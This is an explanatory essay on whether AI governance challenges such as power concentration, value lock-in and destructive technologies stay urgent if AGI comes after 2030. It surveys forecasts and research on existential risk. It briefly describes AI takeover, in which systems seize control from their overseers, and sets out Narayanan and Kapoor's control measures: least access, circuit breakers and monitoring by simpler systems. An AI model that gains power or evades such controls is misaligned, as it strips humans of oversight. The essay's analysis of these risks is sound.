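# Whether AI governance challenges stay pressing if AGI arrives after 2030

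## The question, the ten challenges and the forecasts for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company practices and international agreements through which people try to steer AI. Much recent writing on AI governance treats it as urgent because AGI might arrive within a few years. If AGI arrives after 2030, or even decades later, how much of the case for acting now still holds?

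The question comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse published in March 2025 at Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very fast AI progress. They argued against a view they saw as common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, meaning whether developers can get AI systems to pursue goals compatible with human interests. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if alignment fails, and AI solves every other problem if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some remedies, such as an agreement to share power after AGI, have to be negotiated beforehand.

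They worry mostly about speed. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI does much of the research that improves AI, and they expect it to speed up the rest of technology too. Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year. By their estimate, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends mean the number of AI workers of a given ability can grow 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, it largely determines how fast the total grows.

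They then allow for two kinds of diminishing returns: researchers make the easy discoveries in a field first, and those who work in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work. With both included, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs stop growing, effort rises ten-million-fold. Slow experiments, drug trials and shortages of lab equipment would offset some of that increase, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Human deliberation wouldn't speed up to match. They point out that if the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

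"Grand challenges" is their name for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They list ten:

1. AI takeover: AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests take control from the people overseeing them.
2. Highly destructive technologies*: engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build things atom by atom.
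3. Power-concentrating mechanisms*: automated armies, police forces and bureaucracies free a ruler or a company from needing other people's cooperation.
4. Value lock-in mechanisms*: surveillance, permanently loyal AI and unbreakable commitments let one group entrench its values so that later change becomes very hard.
5. AI agents and digital minds: who answers for AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction), and whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration.
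6. Space governance: who may claim resources beyond Earth, where an early lead could become permanent.
7. New competitive pressures*: rivalry rewards whoever cuts corners on safety, and pushes people to hand more and more functions to AI.
8. Epistemic disruption: AI changes how people form beliefs, for the worse through mass persuasion and for the better through fact-checking and forecasting.
9. Abundance*: very large gains in wealth, which may reach everybody or only a few.
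10. Unknown unknowns: technologies and ideas that nobody has imagined yet.

The asterisks mark the five challenges that Andrew Knott (2025) considers relevant even if AGI comes late or never. His post *Preparing Despite Uncertainty*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 November 2025, eight months after the paper, reviews all ten challenges from the paper. Knott has a doctorate in physics and leads an AI applications team at a small British technology consultancy. He argues that weaker versions of these five challenges already exist, and that neglecting them now makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI does come.

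Knott uses "non-AGI" to mean steady, cumulative improvement in language models, multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text) and agents that never reach full generality. He ties this to a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and describes systems that learn, adapt and are competent at particular tasks but lack general cognitive scope or autonomy. These can be called sub-AGI systems.

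His choice of five is debatable. He leaves out epistemic disruption, although MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. He also leaves out agents, which companies already sell. Both seem more likely to matter in a world without AGI than some of the challenges he kept, so all ten are worth considering.

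MacAskill and Moorhouse write that society will face many grand challenges even without an intelligence explosion, and they never claimed that the ten depend wholly on one. They also write that digital technology already changes faster than the laws and norms that govern it, which they call the pacing problem. An explosion would compress the timeline, turning questions that look remote, such as property rights on asteroids, into questions for the next few years. Their disagreement with somebody who expects AGI late is therefore about how much of each challenge comes from this compression and how much from technology that would arrive anyway.

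### What counts as AGI

Any forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, published a rebuttal. Its author wrote that many people worried about existential risk from AI were among those who pushed back and asked for clearer milestones. In February, a piece in the journal *Nature* argued that the frontier AI of the time should count as AGI.

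Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, has a good explanation for why the term "AGI" is unclear. People began using it in the early 2000s to distinguish a hypothetical general system from the narrow ones that existed, each of which did a single thing, such as reading zip codes or spotting credit card fraud. Those systems were so far from general that nobody needed to define the boundary precisely. The vagueness starts to matter as systems get closer to that boundary.

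The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), thinks it is already debatable whether current systems have reached AGI, though he would set the bar higher than the *Nature* piece does. He therefore forecasts consequences instead, specifically when AI will bring changes on the scale of a civilisation. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He calls this transformative AI, and chooses it as his threshold because plans that have not produced results by then will probably be badly disrupted.

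A system could pass an intelligence-based test years before it passed Ord's. Ord told Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that a new superintelligence would be like an astonishingly bright new graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still a poor choice to run Apple, because it would lack knowledge of the firm's culture, relationships of trust, and the experience of living through a business cycle. He guesses that the gap between raw intelligence and senior-level competence could be anything from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and denies that AGI would shock the economy at all, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes decades. It also warns that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare a near-future system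 AGI.

Depending on the definition of AGI, the claim that it will come after 2030 may be already false, doubtful or quite likely, so two people can disagree about the claim even if they agree about what every machine can do. AGI has already arrived by the *Nature* piece's standard, but by Ord's it probably won't arrive until well into the 2030s.

### Why 2030

2030 is the dividing line because of the cost of training. Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power, or compute. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Benjamin Todd (2025) estimated that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and that better algorithms added about a threefold gain, or roughly twelvefold a year combined. Over five years, that is an increase of about 250,000 times, close to the jump from GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4. Todd projected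 that developers would make a second jump of the same size by around 2028.

Todd cites a projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a model of that size would cost about $10 billion. Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay that out of annual profits of $50 billion to $100 billion, but a further tenfold rise would use up those profits. Todd adds that the research workforce can't keep growing exponentially either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold more before electric power and other constraints limit them. At the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year, that growth would take a little over six years from early 2025, so it could continue until about 2031.

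Todd concludes that the world will either have AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly, which he admits is a simplification. If he is right, reaching 2032 without AGI would be evidence that the methods of the 2020s were not enough, and AGI may then be a long way off. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes how AI might develop in such a world. It would never get good at long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to check, and would remain a tool, though a much better one than today's.

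The argument supports a slowdown in AI progress at about 2030, but not a halt. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better algorithms to keep pushing AI forward after the growth of training runs slows. They also see a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would lead to each generation of AI speeding up the next. AGI in 2033, after a short lull, would count as "after 2030" but would leave governments barely more time than AGI in 2029. AGI in 2055 would leave them much more time, and arguments about late AGI often conflate the two cases.

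### The forecasts, and what they forecast

Ord's essay gathers AGI forecasts from people usually sorted into opposing camps. The early forecasts come from Amodei and from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a middle forecast, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a late one. Ord's own forecast falls between Patel's and Erdil's.

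| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Patel | AI that learns on the job as readily as a human, in any white-collar work | median 2032 |
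| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil | full automation of remote work | median 2045 |

Each row is a forecast of a different event, so the fifteen-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil only partly reflects disagreement. The intervals are more informative than the medians. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. Ord breaks the same distribution down by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. So even the best-known forecaster of early AGI gives a 37% chance that it comes after January 2033. His median is 2030, so he puts roughly half his probability after that year.

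Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which leaves four in five for 2031 onwards. When he spoke to Wiblin on 2 July 2026, his median forecast was still 2038, but he added that he couldn't rule out it arriving in nine months.

Crowd forecasts and surveys are just as spread out, and they change a lot. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. In November 2025, Knott gave the site's median as July 2033. By late July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, and the combined distributions still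 ranged from years to centuries.

Individual forecasters have also changed their dates. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was once 2027, but he has since moved his dates later, while Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord takes all this as a reason to plan for the whole range of dates instead of picking one.

Of the five forecasters in the table, only Amodei treats AGI after 2030 as a remote possibility. In February 2025 he called 2030 "almost certainly" the latest date for AI comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre. The other four consider arrival after 2030 about as likely as not, or likelier. Even people who worry about AGI arriving in 2028 therefore think it could well come after 2030, and by their estimates, a policy that makes sense only if AGI comes by 2030 depends on an outcome with roughly even odds.

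### How strong a system short of AGI can be

AI systems can still be capable before AGI arrives. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best models matched experts on self-contained machine-learning research problems with time limits of up to about four hours, and that the length of task such models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks that length as a "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. METR later cut its values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting its method. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours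 or more. It warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, so the figure for the strongest systems is only a lower bound.

An AI system with a long time horizon on test problems is still some way from being able to do a researcher's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that test problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish. In mathematics, an AI system has disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Ord told Wiblin that he found this impressive because the proof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related, but he doubts that the same systems can work out which questions are worth asking or build new theories. He expects the leading models to make at least one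 blatant error an hour in ordinary conversation.

A system that is brilliant in some areas and unreliable in others can fall short of AGI on most definitions and still be strong enough to matter for several of the ten challenges. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* illustrates this with weapons: an expert who wants to create a new pathogen needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it is good at anything else. The article concedes that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI.

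### Three questions for each challenge

That concession suggests sorting the ten challenges by how far each depends on AGI, and three questions do most of the work.

A challenge deserves governments' attention whatever the date of AGI if its mechanism already operates. The mechanism is the causal route to the harm or benefit, such as a government using AI to pick dissenters out of camera footage. It must be visible in systems that people already use, and a forecast that it will appear isn't enough.

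The challenges differ in whether they grow as AI becomes more capable, short of AGI. Some harms level off once a tool is good enough, because something other than the tool limits them. If a plot fails for lack of money or laboratory skill, for example, a more capable chatbot may change little. Other harms keep growing with each improvement, so they make the years before AGI increasingly dangerous, however many there are.

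The third test is whether the worst form of a challenge requires AGI. It can do so even when the challenge passes the first two tests, as with value lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that states already use AI for video surveillance, and cheaper analysis of more footage helps a government find its opponents. The outcome they fear most is a regime whose AI officials and soldiers stay loyal for centuries because their values can be stored and copied unchanged. That requires machines able to do the work of the people who now administer and defend a state, which is AGI or something very near it. Somebody who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has good reason to worry about surveillance today, but much less reason to draft rules this year for AI officials and soldiers.

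## The case that the challenges stay pressing if AGI comes later

Knott makes two claims that are easy to run together. One concerns the harm that sub-AGI systems do by themselves, and the other concerns the state the world will be in when AGI arrives. In steps, his argument goes like this:

1. AGI may not arrive until after 2030, and perhaps not for decades.
2. In the meantime, sub-AGI systems will keep improving and spreading, and will change government, economic life and security in stages.
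3. Five of the ten grand challenges already exist in weaker forms, and these systems are making them worse.
4. So sub-AGI systems will do serious harm whether or not AGI ever comes.
5. Societies that fail to govern this harm become less stable, more set in bad values and worse at making safe decisions together.
6. Societies in that condition are more likely to suffer a catastrophe when AGI arrives.
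7. So failing to govern sub-AGI systems makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI does arrive.

The direct-harm claim (step 4) follows from steps 2 and 3 and would hold even if AGI were proved impossible. The preparedness claim (step 7) depends on steps 5 and 6 and on AGI arriving eventually. It also assumes, though Knott doesn't say so, that the effects of governing now last until AGI arrives. For example, a law passed in 2026 and repealed in 2031 does little to prepare a country for AGI that arrives in 2045.

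For step 3, he describes how each of his five challenges looks today. Current AI is helping to advance synthetic biology, cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, which makes large-scale harm easier to cause. A few companies control the leading models and the computing power and data behind them. Governments use AI surveillance against their opponents, and algorithms reinforce people's existing ideologies. Firms and states race to deploy AI first, and automated militaries leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. The gains from AI may go to a small group, and job losses would then erode the trust needed to govern later technologies. He describes these trends without measuring them, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

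Steps 5 and 6 get only a few sentences in his post, but they have a longer history in academic work on existential risk.

### Existential risk factors

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the fullest version of those two steps. It takes its definitions from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a tyranny that never ends. An existential risk factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might develop or use weapons they otherwise wouldn't.

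Let X be an existential catastrophe and F some condition. F is a risk factor when P(X | F), the probability of X given F, is greater than P(X | not F). The difference between the two probabilities measures how much F matters.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to show that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe with only the capabilities it already had. Their paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, so the AI it discusses is mostly facial recognition and the recommender systems that choose what people see online.

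Rivalry between states matters most in their account. In 2021, an American commission on AI and national security warned that the country's technological lead was under threat. Such fear can do damage even when it is mistaken, because a government that believes it is in a race has reasons to skip safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and avoid agreements that would slow it down. If the rivalry between two nuclear powers became military, a first strike would be more likely, and a nuclear winter could follow, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals. Tension could also lead states to develop biological weapons. Ord found that the treaty banning them had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. If developers are still skipping precautions when they build AGI, the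 AGI may be unsafe.

The next path involves relations between states and corporations. In early 2021, Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that companies with this much leverage can lobby against laws that would address large dangers. They add that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion, which would rank it 54th among countries by GDP. The Australian case is better evidence than this comparison, which is misleading because GDP counts only the value an economy adds, while revenue counts everything a company sells.

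Surveillance changes the relationship between a state and its citizens. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2019 that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to a wider range of countries, including advanced democracies, than experts had realised. The paper warns that a repressive regime could become permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even without a war or a plague.

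The information ecosystem affects several risks. Social media companies depend on advertising, so their recommender systems favour posts that hold people's attention, often by making them angry. Polarised voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, and legislatures then struggle to act on any big problem. Misinformation also affects what individuals do. Quarantines, masks and vaccination work only if most people go along with them, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many people learned on social media to distrust all three. Public disagreement about the danger of climate change similarly delays a response.

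AI may also help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat this only as another source of tension between states. They link AI more directly to pandemics, because people who want to cause one might use AI to design a pathogen, and to climate change, because training AI systems uses energy. They admitted in 2022 that the pandemic link was speculative.

Most of these paths end in war, disease, climate change or tyranny, none of which requires AGI. The paper therefore supports the direct-harm claim better than Knott's own examples do, because it extends the possible harm to the existential scale. Its support for the preparedness claim is narrower, because only the race between developers leads specifically to unsafe AGI, though a paralysed legislature would presumably handle AGI badly too.

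The main weakness is that nobody has measured how strong any of the paths are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis, in a diagram where every arrow looks equally important. One arrow represents the carbon emitted in training AI, which they put at 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a single language model. That is negligible next to the tens of billions of tonnes the world emits each year, yet the arrow looks just like the one from great-power war to nuclear weapons. They do count arrows, noting that tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk while surveillance affects only one, but they call any conclusion drawn from such counts "speculative at best", which seems right. In terms of the definition, they give reasons to think that P(X | F) is greater than P(X | not F) for several conditions, but they don't estimate the gap for any of them.

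They also deliberately leave out the benefits of AI, and say they did not aim to work out its net effect. The benefits could be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that as societies get richer they spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more likely to turn democratic. If AI makes people richer before it becomes very dangerous, they may approach the dangerous period more carefully. Some technologies also favour defence, such as systems that detect new pathogens early. The same technology can increase one risk while reducing another. Surveillance that helps a dictator find dissidents can also help the police find somebody building a biological weapon.

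Present AI might be lowering existential risk overall. That would undermine the idea that the world's condition is steadily worsening as AGI approaches. The case for governance would remain, because a government can encourage pathogen detection while restricting facial recognition. But the possibility does count against policies that slow all AI equally, since those would give up the benefits along with the harms.

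### Harm that accumulates

On the risk-factor view, AI mostly makes other disasters more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the smaller harms could add up to a disaster of their own. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins their prospects. In her "accumulative" alternative, many lesser disruptions wear down the systems that society depends on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

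She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a faulty trading algorithm, starts in one place and spreads through connections to other systems. Feedback then amplifies it, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Eventually the slowly rising pressure pushes the whole system past a threshold, and it changes abruptly.

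Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who have learned to distrust everything they read won't cooperate with the recovery. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story involves no superintelligence, but its AI does its own maintenance and creative development, which is why new jobs never replaced the old ones. Such systems would come close to AGI on some definitions, so anyone who expects AI to remain a tool until the 2040s should expect a milder version of this scenario.

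One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This shows that damage can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19. For her hypothesis to describe an existential risk, she needs to explain why people couldn't rebuild after a collapse, and connectedness doesn't explain that. She does allow for a weaker version that is easier to believe, in which accumulating harms cause a catastrophe that falls short of an existential one.

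The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to predict anything. She replies that admitting the complexity is an advantage, because governments then know to monitor the connections and look for early signs of instability. This is sensible advice, but it depends on knowing where the thresholds are, and she leaves both the thresholds and the measurement of accumulated risk to future work. She may be right that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one, but without measurements there is little reason to find it more plausible.

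Later writers have used the distinction more than they have tested it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to falling shared prosperity and worse learning, which could feed polarisation. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leaves out accumulative mechanisms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that such harms are hard to assess because they can build up through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. It presents its own scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such a path is typical.

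*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical, questioning the mechanisms in Kasirzadeh's scenario and in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government as AI outperforms human experts in one area after another. It also notes that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. That makes them harder to apply if AGI comes late, because a common reason for expecting late AGI is that progress will slow around 2030. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the harder of the two to apply, since AI that beats experts across many connected fields is AGI or close to it. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends less on AGI, because hacked power grids and a distrustful public don't require AI to outperform experts at everything.

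### An example with invented numbers

The preparedness claim depends on how much strong institutions reduce risk and how likely today's work is to bring them about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe when AGI arrives is 20% if institutions are weak and 10% if they are strong. Strong institutions then lower the risk by ten percentage points. The value of working on them today is those ten points multiplied by the chance that today's work makes institutions strong when they would otherwise have been weak.

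That chance is the probability that the work succeeds before AGI arrives, the improvement lasts until then, and nobody else would have achieved it in time.

| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe under weak institutions | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe under strong institutions | 10% | 10% |
| Present work succeeds in time | 1% | 8% |
| The improvement lasts until AGI | 100% | 50% |
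| Nobody else would have achieved it in time | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that present work makes the difference | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 8 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

The numbers were chosen to give the same result for both dates. With AGI in 2040, reformers have much longer to succeed, but their reforms also have longer to decay, and other people have longer to do the same work. Small changes to the numbers make the results differ. If reforms made in the 2020s were certain to last, the figure for 2040 would double to 16 in 10,000. If the chance that nobody else would have done the work were 10% instead of 20%, the figure would halve to 4 in 10,000. It would also halve if twelve more years of safety research cut both chances of catastrophe in half, because strong institutions would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points.

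The preparedness claim can therefore be true whether a later AGI makes present work more valuable or less. Knott writes that the longer people have before AGI, the more time they have to build resilience, which corresponds to the rise from 1% to 8%. He doesn't discuss the other two parts, which have the opposite effect.

The direct-harm claim, by contrast, matters more if AGI comes later. A reform that reduces fraud or prevents cyber attacks does so every year it lasts, so a longer wait for AGI gives it more years to prevent harm. Someone who is confident that AGI is decades away should therefore justify most present governance by the direct-harm claim.

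Multiplication like this can make almost any work look important. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 8 in 10,000 would save 6.4 million lives on average. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the same reasoning when they say that preventing an existential risk is extremely valuable even if the risk is improbable. But the 6.4 million comes from invented percentages, and nobody has good figures to replace them. The calculation helps show which quantities matter, but it can't justify a budget.

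### Urgency without an intelligence explosion

Knott takes his list of challenges from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which bases their urgency mainly on the speed of a near-term explosion. He sets that explosion aside, so he needs other reasons to think the challenges are pressing.

He does have some, but they often concern a milder danger under the same name. His highly destructive technologies include cyberwarfare and today's autonomous weapons, which are far less destructive than the paper's insect-sized drones and atom-by-atom manufacturing. His examples of value lock-in are what he calls "softer forms of lock-in", not regimes that last for centuries. An ideology that people can abandon in ten years isn't locked in, even if it does harm in that time. The milder dangers may well deserve action, but the case for it has to rest on their own severity and likelihood.

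The paper also argues that much of the preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and compares it to home insurance, which has to be bought before the house is on fire. The comparison works well when a fire could start at any time. Someone who thinks the next thirty years are safe has less reason to pay the premium every year, and might prefer to buy the policy later. But some preparation is useful even without AGI. A system that detects new pathogens also works against natural ones, so a government would want it even if it believed that AGI was impossible. Nearly all the value of rules for territory in other solar systems, however, depends on fast progress.

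### Whether the date changes what to do

Knott concludes that timelines affect how urgently people act and how they allocate resources, but not what ultimately needs to be done. He adds that broader timelines, which spread the probability of AGI's arrival over more years, don't reduce the urgency of AI governance. These two claims are in some tension, because if timelines affect urgency, a later expected date ought to reduce it somewhere. Perhaps he means that uncertainty about the date doesn't justify delay, which is reasonable because someone with broad timelines still gives some probability to AGI arriving soon.

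The claim about what needs to be done is true of the goals. Whenever AGI arrives, people will want it to be safe, governments to be competent, and nobody to use it to seize power. But the plan for achieving those goals depends on when AGI arrives.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from medicine. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, more money for searching for drugs by hand does little, because the new methods will soon find far more. If those methods are thirty years away, the same search could help patients for decades. The same applies to governance. Training today's civil servants to use AI advisers is good preparation for AGI in 2029. If AGI arrives in 2050, many of them will have retired and the software will be unrecognisable, so the training would be worthwhile only if it improved government in the meantime.

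Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk also need different institutions. For decisive risks, she recommends central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for danger building up across banks. She wants both, but a government that expects superintelligence in three years should put most of its effort into the central controls, while one that expects decades of steadily improving tools has more reason to start with the network.

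The plans do overlap, since officials who understand AI, agencies that can hire technical experts and better tools for making decisions would help with early AGI, late AGI and present systems. Knott's claim fits these measures well, and people who disagree about timelines should probably start by working together on them. It fits poorly for measures that have major drawbacks and are useful only if AGI is near, such as slowing a country's AI companies while foreign rivals catch up. A government that expects AGI in 2029 might accept that disadvantage for three years, but one that expects it in 2050 would have to accept it for more than twenty.

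## The case for governing present AI without reference to AGI

A government could instead set the forecasts aside and write rules for the AI that people already use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, recommend this because they expect AI to change the world at roughly the pace that electricity did, which would give ordinary law and regulation time to adapt. Digital rights campaigners such as AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, recommend it because they think that companies and public agencies already harm people with AI, and that talk of AGI helps those organizations avoid accountability.

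Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will spread gradually. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than existed in 2025, and they don't claim to know what would come after it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that systems able to think and generalise much as people do would be AGI or close to it, and that "normal" is a bizarre word for them. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't affect the claims about speed and control.

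### Why the economic effects would take decades

The essay separates three stages that forecasts of AI often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and is the only stage that a laboratory breakthrough speeds up. Application turns a method into products that a hospital or law firm can use. Diffusion is slower still, because people and organisations have to change how they work before the products do much good.

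Some of the best evidence for delay comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. In an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals and courts have reason to be cautious with anything newer. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, an American medical software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

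Electricity was slow for a different reason. Factories gained much from it only once their owners had rebuilt them around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity barely showed in productivity figures. Radiology may be going the same way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. By 2025, according to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

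Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from what people can rely on it to do. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on public roads. This "capability-reliability gap" is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards knowledge of the law, but most of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer. A paper they wrote with others, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) announced in February, proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

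Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if new AI methods arrived arbitrarily fast, which puts them in direct conflict with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of progress in a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers multiply such experiments quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect extra research effort to outweigh these delays. The disagreement is therefore about how far better reasoning can replace a trial that takes five years. Evidence from past technologies can't settle it, because none of them could reason.

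### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI safety should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today are biologically similar to people of the distant past, but better knowledge and tools let them change the climate. An AI system could likewise be extremely capable but have little power if nobody gave it any.

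Losing control of AI would take two steps: capable systems would have to acquire power, and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop AI systems from gaining more power, largely through established engineering methods. A program should have access only to what it needs for its task, circuit breakers should stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable systems can monitor more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking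 that they do it.

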